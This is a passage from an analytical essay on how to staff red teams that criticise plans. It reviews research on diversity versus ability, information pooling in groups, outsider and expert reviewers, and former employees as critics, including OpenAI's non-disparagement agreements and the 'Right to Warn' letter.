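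In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the argument fundamentally flawed and a misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. She objected, among other things, that the diverse teams in the model did well because a random process had selected them, not because they were diverse. Daniel Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that her mathematical criticisms were "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to whether the theorem is valid, and that she didn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. But he thought her point about randomness was valuable. Singer disputed that point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, arguing that diversity does explain the teams' success. He also concluded that researchers should be clearer about how they conceive of diversity and measure it.

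This disagreement affects how a commissioner should choose a red team. The commissioner could pick members at random if random selection were responsible for the result, but if diversity is responsible, the commissioner should look for people who approach problems differently and needs some way to recognise them.

A more serious obstacle to using the result is that it depends on the shape of the problem. The values on Hong and Page's ring are random, so a solution's value can't be predicted from its neighbour's, and an agent that does well there has little real expertise. On a smoother ring, where neighbouring solutions have similar values, teams of the best individual performers do better than diverse teams, although enlarging the set of possible step lengths can give diverse teams the advantage again. Real expertise is presumably closer to the smooth case, since an engineer who found the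 flaws in the last three bridges will probably find some in the next one.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models can't provide reliable evidence about when. That seems right. The models usefully show that choosing the five best individuals can produce a bad team, but a commissioner can't use them to decide whether to replace an excellent engineer with a mediocre one who thinks differently.

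These results also don't show that a team benefits from members of different ages or ethnic groups. When the paper came out, the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained that "diversity" in the study meant differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them, not necessarily differences in race, gender, age or life experience. Later writers have still used the result to argue for recruiting from under-represented groups. There are other good reasons to do that, including fairness, but the argument from the theorem works only if people from different groups bring different methods, which may be true for some tasks and not for others.

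### When one member knows something the others don't

The coverage formula counts a fault as found as soon as one member finds it. A real team also has to get the fault into its report, and groups are bad at this.

Psychologists study the problem with "hidden profiles", decisions in which each member holds different facts and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three imaginary candidates. All three had four unattractive qualities, but Candidate A was the best because A had eight attractive ones, while B and C had four each.

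In 18 groups, every member received all the information, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member learned all of A's bad qualities but only two of the eight good ones. Together, the members of each group still had every fact, and the experimenters had warned them that the others might know things they didn't. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

Discussion didn't correct the members' one-sided information. In one version of the experiment, 61% of the students with partial information preferred B before the meeting, and 75% preferred B after it. They also remembered more of the winning candidate's good points afterward, which most of them had known from the start.

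Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help bring out the case for A, so in a second version they gave half of each group information that favoured B and the other half information that favoured C. These groups chose A slightly less often, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The larger experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues did find a benefit from disagreement, so the 1985 result may reflect its small number of groups. The 1985 experiment is still worrying for dissenters, because across all its conditions there were 25 groups in which three members initially agreed and one didn't, and the lone member's candidate never won.

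Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups whose information was divided among members were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Groups did better when their members mentioned more of the facts that only one of them knew.

Groups can choose badly even when their members have a reason to care about the result, which students choosing an imaginary president may not have. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave group members the same goals and paid them for good choices, and most groups still chose the inferior option. Sharing all the information would help, but even if groups did that and wasted no effort, almost half would still fail, because people judge new facts in the light of the option they already prefer.

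Teams that share more information also tend to perform better outside the hidden-profile setting. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found this relationship in every type of team and task they compared. Success could also explain some of the sharing, since people on a successful team probably find it easier to talk to each other.

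Red teams have one big advantage over these groups because their members don't have to agree. A committee has to choose one president, but a red team can report every fault that any member found. If members list their findings separately before they meet, a discovery won't be lost because the majority talked the dissenter out of it or never heard about it.

Suppose the team in the worked example drops any fault that only one member found, as a group that wants an agreed report might do. Five insiders would then report 81% of type A faults and 2% of type B, while three insiders and two dissenters would report 64% and 23%. The mixed team would do better only if more than 45% of faults were type B, whereas the threshold is 9.5% when teams report everything. A commissioner who recruits people with different views and then asks them for a consensus loses most of the benefit. The rule removes many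 false positives, but an arbiter could do the same while discarding fewer real faults.

### Political opponents on Wikipedia

Hidden-profile experiments give people different facts rather than different views. The best-known large study of people with different views is about Wikipedia, where conservatives and liberals often edit the same article.

*The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) analysed millions of edits to articles about politics, social issues and science. The researchers estimated each editor's politics from how much the editor had contributed to conservative and liberal articles, and checked these estimates against what some editors said about themselves in a survey. Politically balanced teams of committed editors produced higher-quality articles than teams from one side. The pattern was clearest for political articles, but also appeared for social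 issues and even science.

The science result is the most interesting for a red team, because few errors in a science article have much to do with party politics. Perhaps people who distrust each other check each other's claims more carefully. On the discussion pages, polarised teams had longer debates than teams of moderates and focused more on substance, which fits that explanation.

But editors choose which articles to work on rather than being assigned at random, and an article that attracts committed people from both sides may differ from other articles in ways that also improve it. Article quality also isn't the same as the number of remaining faults. Wikipedia has unusual advantages, including written rules about sources and neutrality, and the polarised teams appealed to those rules more often. Opponents who have no agreed way to settle a dispute might produce a much worse article,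 or no article at all.

People with different views may disagree about what counts as a good result as well as about the facts. Hong and Page's agents all share the goal of reaching the highest value, so they never disagree about what counts as an improvement. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) models scientists who judge theories by different standards, and finds that under certain conditions they reach more satisfying results than scientists who all share the same standards. This is closer to the situation of a red team that criticises a moral argument or a charity's priorities, though it's still only a model.

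### Diverse teams at work

The largest body of evidence on diversity comes from ordinary workplaces. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, which they found by searching in 13 languages. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which made it harder to choose a method later because it gave better-looking results.

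The average correlation between diversity and performance was 0.024, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was statistically significant but very small. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 50.8% of the time.

Wallrich and colleagues separated three kinds of diversity:

- **Demographic diversity**, mostly in gender and age, had a correlation of 0.014.
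- **Cognitive diversity**, such as differences in education, personality and values, had a correlation of 0.020.
- **Job-related diversity**, mostly in members' roles and how long they had been there, had a correlation of 0.042.

In the second category, 60% of the results concerned the level or subject of people's education rather than their views. Two graduates in different subjects may agree about everything that matters to a plan. Differences in values are closer to what *Doing EA Better* recommends for a red team, but they had no significant relationship with performance. The results for personality and intelligence were inconclusive.

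Among the demographic differences, diversity in gender and nationality had small positive correlations with performance, while diversity in age and in race or ethnicity had no significant correlation. Wallrich and colleagues suspect that a difference helps more when it brings new knowledge, as a different nationality or degree might, than when it mainly reflects membership in a social group. They admit that the gender result doesn't fit this explanation well and suggest that it may reflect better use of available talent.

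A correlation of 0.024 accounts for less than a tenth of 1% of the variation in performance, which would be very surprising if diversity were one of the main predictors of how well groups think. The statement in *Doing EA Better* that diversity is beneficial "along essentially all dimensions" fits the evidence even less well, since several of the dimensions show no measurable benefit on average.

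Psychologists also use "collective intelligence" in a narrower sense, to mean a score that summarises how a group does on many tasks, as an IQ score does for a person. This sense wouldn't support the claim either, because across 857 groups the score had a correlation of only 0.26 with performance on separate tasks. Even a good predictor of the score might therefore be a poor guide to how well a group criticises a plan.

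The rosier impression in *Doing EA Better* could easily have come from a good-faith reading of the literature. Wallrich and colleagues found stronger relationships in articles that set out to test whether diversity affects performance than in articles that reported the figures incidentally. They also estimated that researchers had published only about a third of the significant negative results one would expect for demographic diversity. The true average for demographic diversity may therefore be a little lower than 0.014.

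These averages count less against mixed red teams than they seem to, because nearly half of the studies were about management teams, usually at the top of a company. A firm's profits depend on interest rates, competitors and luck as well as its board, so even a large improvement in the board's thinking might hardly show up in them. The correlation was 0.011 for firms' financial performance and 0.033 for other outcomes.

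Diversity also seems to help more with work that resembles fault-finding. The correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams, and comparing creative work with other outcomes gave almost the same two figures. Cognitive and job-related diversity were more positively related to performance on complex tasks, but demographic diversity wasn't. These differences are in the expected direction if different knowledge helps people search, but they're small. At a correlation of 0.058, the more diverse of two teams performs better about 52% of the time.

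Individual results vary much more than the averages do. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of true correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22, which means the more diverse team would win between 45% and 57% of the time. Studies of American federal agencies have linked ethnic diversity to better performance in one case and worse performance in another. The circumstances probably matter, but Wallrich and colleagues couldn't identify most of the relevant ones. For example, too few studies had recorded whether members felt safe to speak up, although dissenters seem to need that to be of any use.

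None of this is direct evidence about red teams, and most of the studies only compared teams that companies already had. They do rule out the idea that adding any kind of diversity reliably makes a group much better at its work. A commissioner who wants more coverage has to identify the faults that current members are likely to miss, and then find people who would notice them. For a model of disease spread, that might mean an epidemiologist with a rival theory. For a plan to work in Kenya, it might mean somebody who has lived there, because nationality matters in this case for the knowledge that comes with it.

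### What a mixed team costs

Differences can make a team harder to run even when they don't change its results. Wallrich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues (2021), which combined 94 studies of differences in personality, values and culture. More diverse teams had more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) and worked together less well (−0.13), but performed about as well as other teams (−0.01). Better ideas may have made up for worse cooperation, or neither may have had much effect on the outcomes researchers measured.

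Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found that more demographically diverse teams tend to show more social categorisation, the habit of sorting colleagues into "us" and "them". Team members will presumably be less likely to take an unwelcome fault seriously when one of "them" reports it.

Procedures that help a team use its differences can also cause friction. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better hidden-profile decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict, which might make the decision harder to carry out. That risk matters less for a red team than for a management team, because a red team doesn't carry out the decision. But if a commissioner wants the same critics for the next plan, they may no longer want to work together.

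Mixed teams can also be slower. The polarised Wikipedia editors argued for longer, and people from different fields often need to explain terms that colleagues would take for granted. In the worked example, suppose that briefing the two dissenters takes up all the time of one of the three insiders. The remaining two insiders and the two dissenters find 84% of type A faults and 68% of type B. Dissenters may still be worth including, but the team now beats five insiders only if more than 22% of the faults are type B, compared with 9.5% when briefing takes no time.

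A team of strangers may also fail to use what its members know. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a case to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the right suspect when every member had all the evidence, but groups of people who knew each other did better when each member had clues that the others lacked. The strangers tended to add up their separate opinions, while the acquaintances pooled their information.

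A red team recruited for its differences is in the harder of these two situations, because its members should know different things and will often be strangers. But groups of two acquaintances and one stranger also did well when the clues were divided. A commissioner might therefore add a dissenter to a pair who already work well together, instead of recruiting everyone separately.

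## What do outsiders see, and are they heard?

A dissenter or a stranger on a red team may still work for the organisation whose plan is under review. An outsider doesn't, and usually has less to lose by criticising the plan, because they keep their job and friends even if the report angers the organisation. Outsiders may also know other methods. They haven't spent years among people who share the same assumptions, so they might question a premise that insiders no longer notice.

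Distance can also make outsiders worse critics. They may not know that the organisation tried the obvious alternative and dropped it. They can also spend pages refuting a position that nobody in the group still holds. Effective altruists made this complaint about some academic critiques around the time of their 2022 contest.

"Distance" can mean distance from the subject or from the people. A heart surgeon who inspects another hospital's surgical unit is far from the people there but very close to the subject. Most of the research measures distance from the subject, so its findings are more relevant to expertise than to membership.

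### Problems that insiders couldn't solve

The best-known evidence for outsiders comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems and offer prizes for solutions. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms. The firms' own scientists had failed to solve most of them, sometimes after several years of work. People who responded on the site solved 49 of the 166, or about 30%.

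Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and got 320 usable replies. Each person rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each one-point increase raised the odds of winning by an estimated 3.3%.

This is thin evidence for such a widely repeated idea. Only 39 of the 320 were winners, and the 3.3% estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the relationship weakened, and chance alone would produce one at least as strong about 11% of the time.

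The survey suggests how outsiders might succeed. Nearly three quarters of the winners based their entry at least partly on a solution that they or somebody else had already developed. They seem to have recognised that a method they knew would work on an unfamiliar problem. Winners also tended to list fewer scientific interests than other entrants, although this result was weak too. If it's right, a commissioner should look for a specialist in a different subject rather than a generalist.

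InnoCentive also gave outsiders advantages that a red team usually doesn't. Its staff helped each firm write a two- or three-page problem statement that scientists from many fields could understand, with clear criteria for success. The firms judged entries without knowing who had sent them. The site also attracted many people, with an average of about 241 opening each problem and ten submitting an entry. Across all 166 problems, only about one submission in 22 won a prize.

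A commissioner who appoints two outsiders gets two attempts instead of about ten, and chooses them without first letting hundreds of people look at the problem to see who has an idea. The commissioner may also have no clear test for the outsiders' criticisms, whereas a chemist can check whether an enzyme stays stable. So the InnoCentive results are better evidence for an open call for faults, such as a bug bounty, than for reserving two places on a small team for people from remote fields.

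### Closer reviewers are harsher

Finding a fault is a different task from finding a solution, and reviewing grants is closer to finding a fault. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real competition for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators. Roughly a third had published on the disease area, a third had only co-authored with someone who had, and the rest had no link to the area.

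Each evaluator scored 15 of the 150 proposals on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers assigned the proposals at random, which matters because funders normally send the most technical proposals to the closest experts. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's names, and the evaluators didn't know who else was scoring.

Boudreau and colleagues measured an evaluator's distance from a proposal by how little the proposal's keywords overlapped with those of the evaluator's own publications. They used the standard keywords that librarians assign to medical papers. The most distant evaluators gave scores about one point higher than the closest ones. That's a large gap, since scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after the researchers allowed for differences between proposals and between evaluators.

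Boudreau and colleagues think that experts who work close to a proposal's topic notice more of its details, and that many of the extra details are problems. An outsider can see that a cure for diabetes would be valuable, but it takes a specialist to see that the proposed measurement won't work. If they are right, this is a reason to include insiders on a red team, since its job is to find such problems.

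But nobody knew the proposals' true quality, so the close experts may have given lower scores because they were stricter, not because they found more real faults. Some other explanations look unlikely. If the experts had been sabotaging rivals, for instance, they should have been especially harsh on the very closest proposals, but scores rose steadily with distance.

The experiment also showed little sign that outsiders are more open to novel ideas. The researchers rated a proposal as more novel if a larger share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals got lower scores, and distant evaluators penalised novelty about as much as close ones did. However, all the evaluators were accomplished medical researchers at one university, and someone from a much more distant field might have reacted differently.

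Hiding applicants' names could have removed some of the ordinary politics of reviewing, so Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, looked at 1,450 reviews from a programme where reviewers knew who the applicants were. Reviewers who rated their own expertise higher again gave harsher scores. The programme had recruited reviewers for their expertise, and 90% placed themselves near the top of the scale, so the result is weak evidence about real outsiders. It does suggest that anonymity isn't the only reason experts score more harshly.

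### Knowing the work and liking it

Experts can also be too kind to their own field. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers on grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were better informed about projects in their own area but also biased in favour of them.

To separate knowledge from bias, Li needed to know how good the rejected applications were. She could estimate this because applicants for large NIH grants often have to do much of the research before they apply, and they tend to publish it even if the committee turns them down. She matched applications to the resulting papers and counted the citations. Knowledge should help good applicants and hurt bad ones, because an informed reviewer can tell them apart, while bias should help both.

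Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Citations may also reflect the applicant's quality, so she compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. In a 2013 draft of the same paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li estimated that each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%.

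Banning these reviewers would remove their knowledge along with their bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that a ban would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. Keeping insiders therefore seems to have a real but small benefit. It may be even smaller, because citations come largely from people in the same field and could reward work that is fashionable there.

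Close reviewers were harsher in the medical school experiment but more generous at the NIH. Hiding applicants' names can't fully explain the difference, because Gallo and colleagues found that experts were harsher even when they knew who the applicants were. The studies also measured closeness differently: Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness to a topic, while Li measured closeness to a particular scientist's work. NIH reviewers also discussed applications in committee, where an enthusiast can win over colleagues. Friendship and loyalty to one's field may matter more there than when reviewers score privately.

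If so, the ideal critic knows the subject well but has no close ties to the people whose work is under review. A commissioner reviewing a hospital's plan for a new surgical unit would want a surgeon from another city, not the hospital's own surgeon or a clever economist.

Data from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of research, support the same conclusion. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) compared 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals with what the funded projects achieved over at least five years. Scores from experts in the proposal's specific subject predicted its later success, but scores from other evaluators didn't.

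The experts were generally accurate when they gave a proposal a bad score, but they made large errors when they gave it a good one. This is less of a problem for a red team, since a commissioner mainly wants to know what's wrong. The pattern suggests taking an expert's objections seriously and being more careful with an expert's approval. But it doesn't follow that any outsider can check that approval, because the non-experts' scores carried so little information.

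These results have two weaknesses. The foundation could observe outcomes only for the projects it funded, so Franzoni and colleagues had to correct statistically for the missing outcomes. It also didn't assign reviewers at random. A newer trial, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, planned for December 2025 to January 2026, does assign proposals to reviewers at random.

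Even well-chosen experts often disagree. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* Reviewers picked for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members, though the researchers had expected them to agree more. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. A commissioner may therefore do better to hire three good experts quickly than to spend months looking for the perfect one.

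### An outsider joins the discussion

An outsider can help a group without knowing anything that its members don't. Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale showed this in *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?* (2009), an experiment with members of university fraternities and sororities. Three people from the same house discussed a murder mystery, and a fourth person joined them partway through. The newcomer came from either their own house or a different one, and agreed with two, one or none of them.

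Groups with an outsider did better at the mystery. The researchers found that this was because the existing members behaved differently, not because the outsiders brought new ideas. Members apparently found it awkward to side with a stranger against a friend, so they worked through the disagreement more carefully.

The groups with outsiders were also less confident in their answers and thought their discussions had gone less well. A commissioner who judges a red team by asking everyone how the meetings went could easily dismiss an outsider who improved them.

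It's unclear how far this applies to commissioned criticism. A murder mystery has a right answer, and students from another fraternity aren't very different from the group they join. The benefit also depended on the newcomer being in the room. An outside critic who emails a report doesn't make anyone at the organisation disagree with a friend in front of a stranger, so a commissioner who wants this effect probably needs to invite the critic to meetings.

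### The same criticism from a foreigner

People also tend to take criticism of their group worse when it comes from an outsider than when a member makes the same criticism. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson described it in a 2002 paper whose title begins *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*.

The experiments usually keep the criticism the same and change only the critic's name and background. In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (2004), for example, Hornsey and Imani had Australians respond to criticism of Australia from another Australian, a foreigner who had lived there, or a foreigner who never had. Participants were less defensive toward the Australian. Surprisingly, they were about as defensive toward the foreigner who had lived in Australia as toward the one who hadn't.

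Hornsey and his colleagues argue that listeners' resistance to outside critics has more to do with the critics' perceived motives than with how much they seem to know. Listeners assume that a fellow member criticises the group to improve it, and they don't give an outsider the same credit. In another set of experiments, Hornsey, Trembath and Gunthorpe (2004) found that members lose much of their advantage if they don't seem attached to the group, which could be a problem for people who have left.

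Better arguments may not solve the problem either. Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013) varied both the critic's identity and the quality of the argument, and gave the result in their title, *Shooting the Messenger: Outsiders Critical of Your Group Are Rejected Regardless of Argument Quality*. Beyond Australia, Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois found that Muslims in Indonesia responded worse to criticism of Muslims from a Christian than from another Muslim.

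This is discouraging for outside critics, but most red teams have an easier job than these foreigners did. The experiments typically involve unrequested remarks about a group's character, such as an accusation of racism. An engineer who was asked to inspect a bridge isn't criticising anyone's character by reporting that its bolts are too small. I expect the effect to be much weaker for technical faults like this. It could be strong for what *Doing EA Better* calls "deep" criticism, because telling people that their basic commitments are wrong is much closer to criticising who they are.

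Some of the discounting of outsiders' views is also sensible. Franzoni and colleagues found that domain experts had more influence on funding decisions than other evaluators, and that the experts deserved it. But it is a mistake to discount outsiders who know the subject just because they don't belong to the group.

### Finding a fault and getting it fixed

The earlier worked example, with some more invented numbers, can show the effect of this. Suppose the dissenter in it is an outsider, with a 40% chance of finding each type B fault (a doubtful shared assumption, say) against an insider's 5%. Suppose also that the plan's owners act on 80% of the real faults an insider reports but only 30% of those an outsider reports.

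The insider then gets 4% of type B faults fixed (0.05 × 0.8), and the outsider gets 12% fixed (0.4 × 0.3). The outsider is three times as useful even though the owners ignore most of their reports, and would remain the better choice unless the owners acted on fewer than 10% of them.

With Type A faults, however, such as an error in the budget, the insider finds 50% and gets 40% of the total fixed. The outsider finds 20% and gets 6% fixed. Even if the owners trusted both equally, the outsider would get only 16% fixed. For these faults, a commissioner who works hard to make the organisation listen to outsiders is misdirecting that effort, because outsiders miss most of them.

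The example also shows why judging outsiders by how many of their recommendations an organisation accepts can be misleading. A low rate could mean that the outsiders' reports were wrong, or that nobody wanted to hear them. An arbiter can help determine which.

### Can a commissioner get both?

Briefing outsiders is the obvious way to give them the context they lack. InnoCentive's problem statements are a good model, because they told outsiders what would count as a solution without telling them how to look for it. A longer briefing could prevent more mistaken objections, but it might also pass on the assumptions that outsiders are supposed to question. One way around this is to have outsiders write down their first objections after reading only the plan, then brief them and let them withdraw any that turn out to be wrong.

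Briefing an outsider probably won't make the organisation more receptive, since having lived in Australia didn't help the foreign critic in the experiments. Listeners seem to care more about whether the critic wants the group to do well. An outsider might therefore get a better hearing by explaining why they took the job, or by having helped the organisation before, than by showing how much they know about it. This is an inference from the experiments, and a critic who tries too hard to show goodwill could start to soften their findings.

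Pairing an outsider with an insider could help with both problems. Franzoni and colleagues point out that someone who knows a research method but not the field can judge whether a proposal is feasible, but can't tell whether it's better than what other groups are already trying. An insider can make that comparison. The insider can also present the outsider's findings as their own concerns, which should make colleagues less defensive.

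In the worked example, suppose the insider recognises 70% of the real type B faults that the outsider finds, and presents those to the owners on the outsider's behalf. The owners would then fix 22% of all type B faults (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8), compared with 12% when the outsider reports alone. But if the insider recognises fewer than 37.5% of the real type B faults the outsider finds, the owners would fix fewer than if the outsider reported alone. That could easily happen, since insiders tend to miss type B faults.

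The solution is to let the outsider separately report the faults that the insider didn't accept. If the owners still act on 30% of those, the pair gets 26% of type B faults fixed. The owners might act on fewer because they know that one of their own colleagues was unconvinced, but the pair would still do at least as well as if the insider had a veto.

A commissioner can also hide the critic's identity, so that readers can't reject a criticism because it came from an outsider. Anonymity would also remove some undeserved influence. Franzoni and colleagues found that evaluators who had published in *Science* or *Nature* carried more weight in funding decisions, although their scores predicted success no better than other evaluators' scores.

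Anonymity hides useful information about the critic along with the harmful kind. Readers should trust a structural engineer more than a novelist about a bridge. A commissioner could disclose the critic's qualifications but not their name or employer, although in a small field everyone might still guess who it is. Outsiders may also reveal that they are outsiders by using the wrong jargon. Anonymity also conflicts with putting the critic in the room, which is the arrangement that helped in the fraternity experiment.

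Finally, the commissioner can require the plan's owners to answer each criticism in writing. The case for this is mostly common sense. In conversation, the owners can easily dismiss an outsider by saying that they don't understand the organisation, but in a written reply they have to explain what the outsider misunderstood. If the owners did abandon the criticised position two years ago, they can say so and cite the document that shows it. If they can't find the document, the outsider may have been right about what the organisation still believes.

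Written replies give an arbiter something to check, though a defensive manager can still write a defensive one. They also take a lot of time if an outsider sends 50 objections and 40 are mistaken, so it makes sense to brief the outsider and let them withdraw the weak objections before anyone replies.

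## What do former members add?

Former members need much less briefing than outsiders because they know which alternatives the organisation has already tried, what its jargon means and who really makes the decisions. *Doing EA Better* recommends that red teams recruit them. The idea is appealing because a former member might combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's freedom to speak.

Former members have often tested their objections in argument, too. Someone who argued against a policy for two years before resigning can drop the objections that had good answers. Former members are also unlikely to be arguing for a view they don't hold, especially if leaving cost them money.

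On the other hand, the research on grant reviewers suggested that the best critic knows the subject well but has no close ties to the people under review. Former members have many ties. They may still have friends at the organisation or own shares in it. They may be angry with it, and anyone who gave up a good job has a reason to believe they were right to leave. Some of what they know also goes out of date as the organisation changes.

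### Critics tend to leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people try voice for longer. Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, though they would have been the best at complaining. One of Hirschman's examples was Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad partly because their most demanding customers switched to lorries instead of pressing for improvements.

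Dissenters who stay inside an organization don't always help it. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the resident dissenters, which made their objections predictable and let everyone else feel they had heard the other side. The officials' doubts were sincere, but their dissent had the same weakness as assigned dissent.

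If critics leave an organisation faster than their colleagues, they become scarcer among current staff. As an invented example, suppose 10 of an organisation's 100 employees seriously disagree with its plans. Each year 30% of the remaining critics leave, compared with 10% of everyone else, and nobody replaces them. After two years, critics make up 6% of the remaining staff and 23% of the people who have left. A commissioner who recruits only current staff will struggle to find critics. But 77% of the leavers never seriously disagreed with the plans, so having left isn't a sufficient reason to recruit someone.

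Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. By May 2024, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left. Four of them appear not to have signed the letter. Not all eight chose to leave, since OpenAI had reportedly fired two for alleged leaks, but those firings also left the company with fewer internal critics.

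### Can former members be trusted?

Sociologists of religion have argued about this for decades, because former members provide much of the damaging information about new religious movements. In *The Politics of Religious Apostasy* (1998), David Bromley argued that the way people leave affects the stories they tell. Some leave quietly, on terms agreed with the group. Whistleblowers take evidence about a particular practice to an outside authority. Bromley used "apostate" only for people who join an organised campaign against their old group. He thought such campaigns encourage a standard story, in which the group captures an innocent person who later escapes.

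Bryan Wilson, another sociologist, doubted that researchers or courts could rely on apostates at all, since apostates have to justify both joining and leaving. Trudy Solomon's survey of former Unification Church members gives this view some support. Those with more exposure to the anti-cult movement had more negative attitudes toward the church, although they may have sought out the movement because they were already hostile.

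But current members also have reasons to slant their accounts. Benjamin Zablocki compared accounts of religious communities from people who had left and people who had stayed, and found them about equally reliable. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi pointed out that when religious groups ended in disaster, hostile former members had usually been closer to the truth than sympathetic scholars. Deborah Layton escaped from the Peoples Temple settlement at Jonestown, Guyana, in May 1978. In June she swore that its leader was rehearsing a mass suicide, and more than 900 people died there in November.

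Beit-Hallahmi's argument also has a selection problem, because people forget the former members who predicted disasters that didn't happen. Still, Layton's case suggests a sensible way to use such testimony. She described events she had seen and that an investigator could have checked. Her hostility was a reason to check them carefully. It would have been a much stronger reason for doubt if she had offered only a general opinion of the group's leader.

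The same distinction is useful for former employees of AI companies, though these companies aren't religious sects. Former employees tend to mix reports of what they saw with forecasts of what AI will do. Having worked at a laboratory gives them a large advantage in reporting but probably a much smaller one in forecasting.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

The clearest case of former members revealing something concerns the terms on which they left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as adding that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Employees who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI,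 said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company later.

An outsider could hardly have discovered this, because the agreement silenced the people who knew about it. Within about a week, Altman confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, though he said OpenAI had never used it and that he hadn't known about it. According to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*, the company's chief strategy officer told staff that the provision dated from 2019.

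Altman's claim of ignorance is harder to assess. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* describes leaked documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that put employees' equity at risk. His signature makes his claim less plausible, although executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees, promising not to cancel anyone's vested equity and saying it wouldn't enforce the non-disparagement terms, NBC Los Angeles reported. The company made an exception for terms in which both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly describes a release for "a majority" of past employees. One former employee said that papers he signed on joining still limited what he could say.

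A lack of criticism from former members is informative only if they are free to speak. For example, a commissioner who asked OpenAI's former staff for criticisms in 2023 might have heard very few, and could easily have taken that as a good sign.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the Senate hearing

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter about these restrictions, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because they focus on illegal activity and many AI risks are not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism that protects trade secrets, and to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and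 an independent organisation. They said employees should be free to go to the public until such a channel existed.

The signatures provide some evidence that leaving makes it easier to speak. Five of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed gave their names, while none of the four current employees did.

The letter revealed little about any particular model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Keach Hagey's later reporting for *The Optimist* (2025), her book about Altman, supported the complaint by describing a Microsoft test of GPT-4 in India that the two companies' joint safety board hadn't approved. A commissioner who dismissed the complaint in June 2024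 because of Microsoft's denial would probably have made a mistake.

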